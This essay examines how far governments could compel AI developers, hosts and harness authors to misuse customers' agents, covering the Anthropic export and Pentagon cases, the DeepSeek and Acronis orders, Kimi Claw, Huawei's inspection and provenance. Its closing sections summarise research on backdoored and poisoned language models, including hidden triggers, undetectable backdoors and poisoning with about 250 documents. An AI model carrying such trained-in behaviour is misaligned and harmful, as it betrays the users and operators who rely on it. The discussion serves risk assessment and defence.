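European governments have worried about the US government's powers for years, though they rarely treat the United States as an enemy. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate way to challenge surveillance under section 702. A new agreement in 2023 relied on an American review court to hear complaints about surveillance, and the EU's General Court upheld the agreement in September 2025.

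Legal redress has not removed the concern about control. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened. A month earlier, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but the prosecutor could still have lost his account.

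The prosecutor's case is closer to the Kaspersky argument than most data protection disputes are. It suggests that a government's sanctions can interrupt an ordinary service to someone in an allied country, without new surveillance powers. An organization that gives an American AI agent control of its mail, code and servers could lose access to its code and servers as well as its email.

### The models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026

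On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. The company disagreed with the rationale but complied. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that it took both models down. Obeying the order by blocking foreign internet addresses would have been hard, since many foreigners use American ones.

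The government gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review. Anthropic restored the models the next day.

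This was compelled withholding. The Commerce Department had warned that Russia might demand the same misuse from Kaspersky, though there is no public record of Russia doing so. The American order differed from the one the department feared because it was public and did not single out a customer for attack. These differences matter to someone judging the government's motives, but much less to a foreign firm whose agent stopped working. That firm could switch to another model if its harness allowed it, though perhaps with worse results.

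China may also limit foreign access to its top models. Its commerce ministry discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report summarized in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The limits would do less immediate harm to customers who had already downloaded open weights, because they could keep running those models.

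### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the military could use Claude, the company's family of models. After signing a $200 million contract in July 2025, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), this restricted both the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

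The department had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The rulings conflict over the government's conduct, but neither cancelled the other because they concern separate legal powers.

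In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) reads the ruling as accepting the Pentagon's central point, that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This concern resembles the first premise of the Kaspersky argument, because it assumes that a supplier keeps power over a product after the customer adopts it. The second premise does not apply, because no foreign government had leverage over Anthropic.

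The two cases also involve opposite fears about a developer's independence. American officials distrusted Kaspersky because it might be unable to refuse its government, while the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic because it had refused and might do so again when the military needed the model. Both worries are reasonable for a customer who wants control, but a developer cannot satisfy both kinds of customer, because the more readily it obeys its own state, the less foreigners can trust it.

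In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of "hostility or bad motive" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). If a supplier's ability to restrict its model is enough alone, the Pentagon could exclude almost any supplier of a hosted model. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably grant the request, given its record of reversing panels that had sided with the executive. The designation was still in effect then.

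### How much hostile intent matters

Supporters of the Kaspersky orders can reply that the US government based them on Russia's attacks on American computer systems as well as on Kaspersky's access and exposure to Russian law. On this view, a German hospital can reject Russian antivirus software and keep Microsoft's without contradicting itself, because the United States does not try to sabotage German hospitals.

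Judging a developer by its home country works fairly well between allies and badly between rivals. Chinese officials also regard the United States as a hostile intelligence power, and they can cite better public evidence of supplier misuse than American officials have produced against Kaspersky. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The two agencies rigged the machines to read the messages of governments that used them. Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries, and a buyer who judged it by its Swiss address would have seen no reason to worry.

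Intent can also change faster than an organization can replace its software. Germany issued its warning about Kaspersky less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Danish officials choosing American software in 2015 had little reason to plan for an American president who would demand Greenland. A customer that weighs intent has to consider how long it would take to leave a supplier if relations worsened.

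### How much courts and public refusals help

Independent courts make a difference. The British tribunal ruled against its government on secrecy, a New York judge rejected the Justice Department's reading of the All Writs Act, and a California judge ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon. In Russia, by contrast, Telegram lost in the Supreme Court, and the European Court of Human Rights found the country's surveillance law inadequate. Officials who expect a judge to examine an order also have a reason not to ask for anything plainly unlawful.

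These courts protect foreign customers less than they protect citizens and companies. Section 702 targets foreigners abroad because American constitutional law gives them little protection. Yahoo fought a directive under an earlier version of the program and lost before a secret court in 2008, after the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. The public did not learn of the threat until 2014. Britain's tribunal took until November 2026 to confirm a notice that newspapers had reported in February 2025. These delays matter because a court that finds an order unlawful cannot retrieve files that an intelligence agency has already read.

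Apple's refusal in 2016 is stronger evidence. The company openly defied its own government's demand to weaken a product, and it kept its staff, headquarters and largest market. Telegram, by contrast, had most of its business outside Russia when it defied the FSB. Comparable defiance by a company that remained based in Moscow or Beijing is hard to find, which is a good reason to think American developers have more room to refuse.

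Public refusals are a biased sample, though, because a company under a secret order cannot disclose whether it refused or complied. The Anthropic cases are also mixed evidence. The company resisted the Pentagon's terms, sued and won in one court, which a developer under an authoritarian government could hardly expect to do. But it lost military business, and it obeyed the export order while calling the rationale wrong. Other developers can see what Anthropic lost by resisting, and some will probably decide not to resist.

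### A country's risk or a customer's risk

How easily a government can compel a developer depends mostly on where the developer has its people, data and business. Whether the government would want to depends on the customer. Consider four customers of the same American hosted agent:

- **The Pentagon** has no reason to fear an American order to spy on it. Its concern is that the developer might restrict the model.
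- **A German hospital** faces a small risk of interference, though a foreign minister's medical records might interest American intelligence.
- **A Chinese chip designer** that the United States is trying to hold back faces a much larger risk of copied designs or a sudden loss of service.
- **A Russian journalist** who investigates the FSB may be safer with the American agent than with a Russian one, since the government most likely to want the notes is at home.

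The risk therefore depends partly on the developer's country and partly on that state's relation to the particular customer. Access and exposure to state orders are not always enough to justify excluding a developer. An American agency could still reject Kaspersky, and a Chinese ministry could still reject Palo Alto Networks, if each can explain why the company's home state would target it.

The 2017 directive fits this reasoning better than the 2024 sales ban does. Russian intelligence has an obvious interest in American government computers, but little interest in the files of a bakery in Nebraska. The Commerce Department can reply that a state could use the bakery's computer to attack someone else, or disrupt a million ordinary machines at once. That argument is sound for malicious updates, because many unimportant customers together make a national target, but it is much weaker for copied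 files, because most of those customers have nothing that Russia wants.

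## Who counts as the developer of an AI agent

Kaspersky wrote its antivirus software, ran the servers behind it and sent out its updates, so American officials had only one company and one government to consider. An AI agent often has several makers in several countries. Suppose the German hospital buys its agent from a reseller in Munich. A company in Hangzhou trained the model and published the weights, a firm in Paris trained it further on medical software, and an American company runs it in a data center in Frankfurt. A programmer in Vienna wrote the harness, and volunteers unknown to the hospital wrote the add-ons that connect the agent to the billing system.

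Provenance means who made, modified, hosts and controls a product, and where they are based. The hospital needs to know this for each of the agent's makers separately, rather than ask whether the agent is Chinese or German. A government can compel only the makers within its reach, and some makers have far more power over the hospital's computers than others.

### What a government could force each maker to do

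The table assumes that the model has open weights and that a different company or person fills each role.

| Maker | Copying data out | Altering systems | Revealing weaknesses | Withholding service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that trained the model | Only through behavior it trained into the weights, and only if the agent can connect to the outside | Yes, through trained-in behavior, such as writing weak code in certain situations | Knows little about the customer, but may know how to manipulate its own model | Cannot switch off downloaded weights; can stop publishing new ones or tighten the license |
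| Firm that trained it further | The same, for its own version | The same | The same | The same |
| Host | Yes; it receives everything the agent reads | Yes; it can change the model or the instructions sent with each request | Yes, if the agent reviews the customer's code | Yes |
| Author of the harness | Yes, through an update | Yes, through an update | Yes, through an update | Can stop updates, or lock customers out if the program needs an account |
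| Authors of add-ons | Whatever the add-on can reach | Whatever the add-on can reach | Whatever the add-on can reach | Only the add-on's own function |
| Reseller | Usually just account records, unless it also runs the agent | Only if it delivers or runs the software | Knows which customers use which versions | Yes, by ending the license |

The host can do the most, and at any time. If a government wants one hospital's records, the host can start copying them that afternoon. An order to the company that trained the model can't change weights the host has already downloaded. That company would have had to train the model to copy records before releasing it, without knowing which hospitals would adopt it, and tie the behavior to a trigger the model could detect later, such as an organization's name. The company could add the behavior to its next version, but the host decides whether to install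 that version.

The harness is the part of an agent most like Kaspersky's software. It holds the passwords and runs the commands, and an update can change how it handles both. Harnesses are easy to overlook because many are free.

When a second company trains a model further, both companies count as its developers. The firm in Paris may not know what the company in Hangzhou put into the weights, and the Paris firm's training may leave a hidden behavior in place. Selling a product under a reseller's brand can hide everyone else who made it, as happened with the Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

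### The order against DeepSeek

On October 20, 2026, the US government published an order removing the products of DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, from federal civilian agencies' systems. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law created an interagency council to review suppliers and recommend which to exclude. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, the law grew out of the 2017 directive against Kaspersky.

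News reports give different dates for Mullin's action. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates his letter June 26. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) both report that the order's cover lists July 24 as its original release date, and Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also places it in July. The later date is better supported, and it means the order was almost three months old when the public first saw it.

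Agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately. They also had to remove the companies' products immediately or request an exception. Bot Mutiny reports that a written request had to arrive within 60 days of the order, with a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical function, and that CISA decides whether to grant it. (Johnson describes the 60 days as advance notice, which does not match the wording Bot Mutiny quotes.) Counting from July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before publication. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a company that sold them a tool built on DeepSeek may have had no chance to argue for an exception.

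The US order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies does not cover national security systems or systems for the most sensitive intelligence. Congress had already restricted DeepSeek on national security systems in December 2025. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private companies and individuals can still use the products. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025.

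Mullin's reasons closely resemble those in the Kaspersky orders, and like Elaine Duke in 2017, he based his argument on what could happen. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. Opening an account on DeepSeek's own service reveals personal information, and the company may track its users. Text that employees or contractors type into its applications could reach China and yield useful intelligence about Americans or government programs. Mullin added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and that researchers had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

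### DeepSeek's model on an agency's own servers

DeepSeek runs its models through an app and a paid service, and it also publishes their weights. Most of Mullin's reasons no longer apply when an agency runs those weights itself.

| Mullin's reason | DeepSeek's own app or service | The same model on an agency's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach servers in China | Applies | Does not apply |
| Accounts reveal personal information and allow tracking | Applies | Does not apply, because nobody opens an account |
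| Chinese agencies can get into the company's infrastructure | Applies | They could have influenced training before release, but this gives them no way into the agency's servers |
| The iPhone app has critical flaws | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
| The models may contain malware or vulnerabilities | Possible | Possible |

The last reason covers two dangers. A downloaded model can carry ordinary malicious code, because some file formats for weights allow a file to run commands when someone loads it. An agency can largely avoid this by using formats that store only numbers. The other danger is hidden behavior in the weights, which a scan for malicious code would not find.

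Mullin offered little support for either danger. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written audit of the document, the only research he cited for the sentence about malware was a study of the iPhone app. The audit also found no reference to NIST's two evaluations of DeepSeek's models, which would have been more relevant. The app and the weights are separate products, and a company with careless app developers can still have a careful training team. For a model on an agency's own servers, the public case is that the model might have a hidden behavior, but the study Mullin cited examined the app.

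The order may still be sensible for the government. Agencies have plenty of other models, and in FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*, the Department of Agriculture reported a single attempt to reach DeepSeek from its systems since that January. Agencies lose little by removing something few people use, much as they did with Kaspersky's federal licenses. A blanket rule is also easier to enforce than one that depends on where each copy runs. However, a hospital or a bank may have fewer alternatives, and shouldn't take the order as evidence that DeepSeek's weights are dangerous.

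### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It doesn't define "implementations" and never uses the word "weights", according to The Stochastic Parrot. At least four kinds of product could fall under the phrase:

- **A product that sends requests to DeepSeek's service.** Here all the worries about data in China apply, whatever name is on the product.
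- **A product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server.** The customer's data stays with the American host.
- **A model that another company trained further.** In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship.
- **Software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code.** The words "developed using" can bear this reading, though it would be very hard to enforce.

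DeepSeek has also built on an American model. In January 2025 it published versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained further on R1's answers. Most of the work on those weights was American, and a Chinese company made the last changes. They are surely DeepSeek products under the order, since the company released them under its own name. It would be harder to say whose products they were if a startup trained them a third time and renamed them.

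Agencies must also find such products before they can remove them. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls this a major tracking challenge. An agency can search its network for traffic to DeepSeek's servers, but a renamed copy of the weights on a contractor's machine produces no such traffic. The agency would have to ask the contractor, which might have to ask its own suppliers.

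The day the order appeared, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing trade. Her complaint is weak when applied to DeepSeek's own service, because Chinese authorities had used the same reasoning against American security software in January. It is stronger when applied to a ban on weights that never send anything to China.

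Johnson also argues that some of Mullin's privacy concerns would apply to American models. For a US agency, the difference is which government can demand what its employees type, so the case for the order depends almost entirely on the reasons about Chinese law. Those reasons would apply equally to Moonshot's Kimi models and Alibaba's Qwen models, yet the order names only DeepSeek. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Kimi without breaching it. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, praised the order and promoted his own bill, which would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. The bill would remove the inconsistency but extend the weakest part of the order, its treatment of locally run weights, to many more products.

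### Kimi Claw

Moonshot fills most of the roles for Kimi Claw, which it announced on February 15, 2026. Moonshot AI's *Deploy OpenClaw in the cloud* describes how a paying customer clicks a button and Moonshot sets up an agent on a cloud server within a few minutes. The company supplies its own Kimi K2.6 model and web search, and customers can connect the agent to chat services such as WeChat. Because Moonshot trains the model, hosts it and controls the machine where the agent works, it could carry out all four misuses.

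According to Moonshot AI's *Deploy OpenClaw in seconds*, customers can instead install the agent on their own computer or link an agent they already have by adding a Moonshot plugin. The files then stay on the customer's computer until the agent sends them to a model. But a customer who gives instructions through Kimi trusts Moonshot to relay them, and Moonshot could presumably change them.

The agent program, OpenClaw, is free software written by an Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, rather than a Chinese company. On the day Moonshot announced Kimi Claw, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support, according to Tech.eu's *Austrian creator of viral OpenClaw joins OpenAI* (2026). OpenClaw's add-ons come from an open marketplace, ClawHub. Attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious add-ons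 there within weeks, according to IAPS. These add-ons could record everything a user types or steal saved card details, and the attackers didn't need an order from any government to make them.

Moonshot's legal address is another complication, because customers who accept Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) contract with Moonshot AI PTE. LTD., a company in Singapore. IAPS found that the Singapore company was four months younger than the Beijing company, and that the privacy policy IAPS read mentioned neither China nor Singapore. Moonshot has since disclosed more about its link to Beijing. A version of Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* that covers the Kimi Claw app traces the team to Beijing Moonshot Technology. Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) names the same company as the operator of Kimi and the Kimi Claw app.

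The Singapore company may matter if a customer wants to sue, but it offers little protection against a Chinese order, because officials can go to the people in Beijing who run the service. Z.ai, another AI service with a Chinese developer, has an arrangement like Moonshot's. Its *Privacy Policy* names a Singapore company as the controller of users' data. Judging either service by the address in its terms would repeat the mistake of Crypto AG's customers, who trusted a Swiss address.

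IAPS argues that services like Moonshot's Kimi Claw could become a greater national security risk than TikTok. TikTok learns what people watch in one app, while an always-on agent can see and act on nearly everything its user does on a computer. Moonshot must obey Chinese law, including Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, and its privacy policy lets it share data with affiliates and keep data as long as legal obligations require. Its model cost about an eighth as much as a leading American one, which could attract many customers before the government acted. IAPS therefore recommends a joint security assessment, a public warning, support for American alternatives, and considering whether to ban such services from federal devices.

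The argument about access is convincing, but the legal argument relies on the disputed broad reading of Article 7. The privacy clauses are weaker evidence because companies in many countries have similar ones. The comparison with TikTok also depends on Kimi Claw becoming popular, and IAPS does not say how many users it has.

The memo also combines OpenClaw's security flaws with the risk from Chinese law, though the two problems need different remedies. The flaws are present wherever the program runs, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) warns about them without singling out Chinese hosts. The device ban that IAPS suggests would cover Chinese AI services and every OpenClaw agent, even one that runs an American model on an American server. Banning such an agent may be wise because of the security flaws, but Chinese law is not a reason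 to do it.

Other companies can also host Moonshot's models. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models as part of its own service. Customers there send their prompts to Databricks, so nearly all of the memo's argument about surveillance no longer applies. They still depend on what Moonshot put into the weights, which could include hidden behavior.

### American products built on Chinese models

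Cursor, a popular programming tool from the American company Anysphere, has almost as many makers as the imaginary hospital's agent. In March 2026 Anysphere released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained. Anysphere acknowledged this after a user noticed Kimi's name in the model's identifier. Lee Robinson of Anysphere said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing work behind the final model. Anysphere did the further training and wrote the harness, and Fireworks AI, another American company, hosted the model.

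In this arrangement, Moonshot never receives Cursor users' code, so Chinese officials could not order it to copy that code. They could have asked Moonshot to build a hidden behavior into K2.5 before its release, but the behavior would have had to survive a great deal of further training. Anysphere could misuse its customers' access much more easily than Moonshot could, and it answers to American law. The omission was still a failing, because customers who wanted to weigh the remaining risk didn't know it existed.

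Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In April 2026 two House committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere why they had chosen Chinese models and about any contact with the developers, as Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports. In July the committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) acknowledges that companies pick these models for their ability, low cost and ease of customization.

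In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee jointly reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen argued that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower because anyone can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

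The comparison holds for tracing but works less well for removal, because nobody has to climb a tower to replace a model. The committee estimates that replacement can still take months, which is plausible for a product tuned around one model's behavior. Moonshot has limited power to withhold service, since it can't recall weights that Anysphere has downloaded. But it can set harsher terms for the next version, and the committee notes that new Chinese licenses already require some large companies to negotiate separate agreements.

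Some of the committee's other evidence concerns different dangers. Public reports attributed the fall 2026 hacking of several South Korean banks to someone using a Chinese hacking tool that contained a DeepSeek model. This is a reason to worry about powerful models that anyone can download, but it isn't evidence that a Chinese model turned against the company running it or that a government forced a developer to do anything. The committee also alleges that Chinese developers copied abilities from American models and receive subsidies, which doesn't matter for Airbnb's customers, though it may matter a good deal for trade policy.

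### The order against Acronis

In 2025, before the government excluded DeepSeek, the Director of National Intelligence used the 2018 law to exclude Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. Backup software has to read everything it saves and can overwrite it when restoring, so it needs access similar to an antivirus program's. The order took effect on July 11, appeared on a government contracting website on September 18, and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). It bars Acronis and its affiliates from intelligence agencies' contracts and requires their products to be removed from those agencies' systems and from other systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

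The government gave the public no reasons. The listing reproduced in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* refers only to information in a notice sent to Acronis. The council may use evidence that is not public. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) says the company has limited options for recourse. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that contractors must not use the excluded products in their work for these agencies, but according to the National Law Review, they have to guess what counts as "use".

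An outsider can check each of Mullin's reasons for removing DeepSeek against a different arrangement, but nobody outside the government and Acronis can do that with the Acronis order. The officials may have worried about an owner, a group of engineers, a flaw in the software or an actual incident. Their order deserves some weight because they had access to secret intelligence. But a hospital that backs up its records with Acronis can't tell from the order whether to move its data, restrict the supplier's remote access, install a fix or do nothing.

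Acronis's founder, Serg Bell, was born in Leningrad, but his birthplace gives Russia no legal power over a Swiss company and can't substitute for the missing reasons. He has been a Singaporean citizen since 2001, and in 2024 the Swedish investment firm EQT agreed to buy a majority of Acronis. The company long employed engineers in Russia, and it would have been a serious concern if engineers there could still reach customers' systems in 2025.

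The law began with Kaspersky, but it doesn't require a company to be foreign. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the appeals court relied on a broad reading of the act when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco.

### Provenance and nationality

Provenance is good evidence of who could receive a secret order and what they could do if they obeyed it. It is weak evidence that anyone has given such an order, and it can't establish that a particular set of weights contains a backdoor. It also goes out of date, even when the model or code stays the same. Moving a Kimi model from Moonshot's servers to Databricks changes who can read the prompts, and Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, acquired an American employer when he took a job at OpenAI.

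Labeling a model by nationality obscures these differences. When the House committees opened their investigation, their chairmen objected to companies building products on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). The phrase does not distinguish a copy of Qwen on an American server from an account with a service in Beijing. It also implies that the developers share their government's politics, which the argument from legal compulsion does not require.

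The same shortcut can cast suspicion on individuals. Suppose the firm in Paris employs an engineer who was born in Hangzhou, has lived in France for twenty years and writes documentation. Her colleague was born in Lyon, works from Shanghai and can publish new model weights without anyone's approval. Chinese officials could arrest him, and anything published from his account could reach every customer. A security review that started with birthplace would focus on her and miss the risk he poses.

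A government can put pressure on people abroad by threatening relatives who still live in the country, so someone in Paris may face pressure from the Chinese government. But a person's birthplace or surname doesn't reliably show whether they have such relatives, whether they are close to them, or whether any official knows about them. The risk isn't limited to Chinese employees, since criminals and other governments also threaten families.

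Governments and companies use nationality anyway because it is easy to check. The American export order of June 2026 cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's two best models, whatever their jobs. Kaspersky used analysts of non-Russian origin to make its internal investigation more credible. The firm in Paris would do better to require a second person's approval before anyone can publish new weights. That would restrain the man in Shanghai and work just as well against a bribed employee in Paris.

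## What technical testing can and cannot show

A customer who wants to know whether a product contains a backdoor (a hidden behavior or entry point that someone other than the user can exploit) has to examine the product as well as where it came from. Security engineers have long done this with ordinary software, but one of the most thorough public attempts, Britain's inspection of Huawei's telecom equipment, ended with officials unwilling to vouch for the company's future products. AI models are harder to inspect than that equipment was.

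### Source code and the delivered program

Programmers write software as source code, which a tool called a compiler translates into the machine code that a computer runs. A reviewer who reads the source code can look for hidden passwords, unexplained connections to outside servers and missing security checks. Kaspersky has invited governments and customers to do this at what it calls transparency centers. But a large product has millions of lines of code, and a supplier who wants to hide a flaw can make it look like an ordinary mistake, such as a forgotten security check.

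The reviewer also has to confirm that the program on customers' machines came from the code under review, usually by compiling the source independently and comparing the result, byte for byte, with the file the supplier delivers. Honest suppliers often fail this comparison because compilers may write the date or folder names into their output, so the supplier has to set up a build process that others can repeat exactly. A match covers only one version, so the reviewer has to repeat the comparison after every update.

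A matching build can still contain a backdoor added by the compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson described how to do this. He altered a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program, which checks users' passwords. He then made the compiler recognize its own source code and add both alterations to any new copy of itself. After that, he could delete every trace of them from the source. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but recompiling both with the altered compiler would recreate the backdoor.

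Thompson had actually done this, according to the notes in *Trusting Trust*. A colleague caught it because a bug made the compiler one byte larger each time it compiled itself. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." That is too pessimistic as practical advice. In his PhD dissertation, David A. Wheeler later worked out a countermeasure that rebuilds the suspect compiler with the help of a second, unrelated one and compares the results. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The reviewer still has to trust something, but can choose tools that no single supplier or government controls.

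### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in 2010 to help British security agencies decide whether to trust the Chinese company's equipment, and an oversight board followed in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK Report*. Huawei paid for the center, but Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* describes its staff as independent experts. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* notes that Ernst & Young audited the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern.

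The center's staff read Huawei's source code and tested its products for years. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the center had provided assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18, the board could offer "only limited assurance". A year later, it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised.

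Much of the trouble came from careless engineering. In the software of one mobile base station, inspectors found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Some were old enough to have publicly known flaws, and fixing a flaw in one copy would leave it in the others. Huawei's build process was also so disorderly that the center struggled to show that the source code it had reviewed was the code running on British networks. Without that link, even a perfect review of the source code could not establish that the equipment was secure.

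According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the 2019 report called these defects "serious and systematic" but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference. Ruling out state interference as the cause would not make the equipment safe. A state that learns of an accidental flaw can exploit it without Huawei's help, and a deliberate flaw is hard to distinguish from many accidental ones.

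In 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in Huawei equipment already in use, Converge Digest reported. The board said its continued lack of confidence did not mean British networks had become more vulnerable than the year before (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). A later report found "considerable progress" in some areas but "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

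The center did find flaws, which operators could then fix or work around. But its experience suggests that others can check software well only if the supplier has built it carefully, and that ten years of access to the source code may not be enough otherwise.

### Why models are harder to inspect

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for the files around a model, but finding a hidden behavior in the weights requires a different kind of search. The weights are billions of numbers and contain no readable instruction such as "copy the patient list", so a reviewer cannot search them as they would source code.

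An alternative is to run the model and watch what it does. A test reveals a hidden behavior only if the input meets the condition that sets off the behavior, called the trigger. If one request in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 percent chance of including it. An attacker can make that chance far smaller by choosing an unusual phrase as the trigger.

Models have no real counterpart to a matching build, either. Few developers publish their training data, and repeating the training of a large model would be very expensive and probably not produce identical weights. A customer can check that a downloaded file is the same one everybody else received, but not that it came from the training the developer describes.

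### How well a backdoor can hide

Testing has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company could have built the model so that a tiny change to any application gets it approved.

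Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input where it misbehaves. They also proved that, for certain simple kinds of model, even someone with the weights and training data cannot feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. This stronger result rules out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor, but it doesn't cover the large language models inside agents or show that real backdoors will escape detection.

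Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If a model can learn a trigger rule that way, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. But the defender must first obtain such examples, and a developer acting under a state's orders is not limited to poisoned labels, because it controls the whole training process and can change the weights directly.

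An outsider may be able to plant a backdoor without the developer's help. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest model learned from some forty times as much text as the smallest. In their main experiments the backdoor only made a model produce gibberish, which is much simpler than sabotaging a hospital's login system. Still, the finding makes a model's origin a less reliable guide to whether it has a backdoor. A Russian agency might be able to plant one in an American developer's model by getting a few hundred documents into the training data, without any legal power over the developer.

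### How well detectors work

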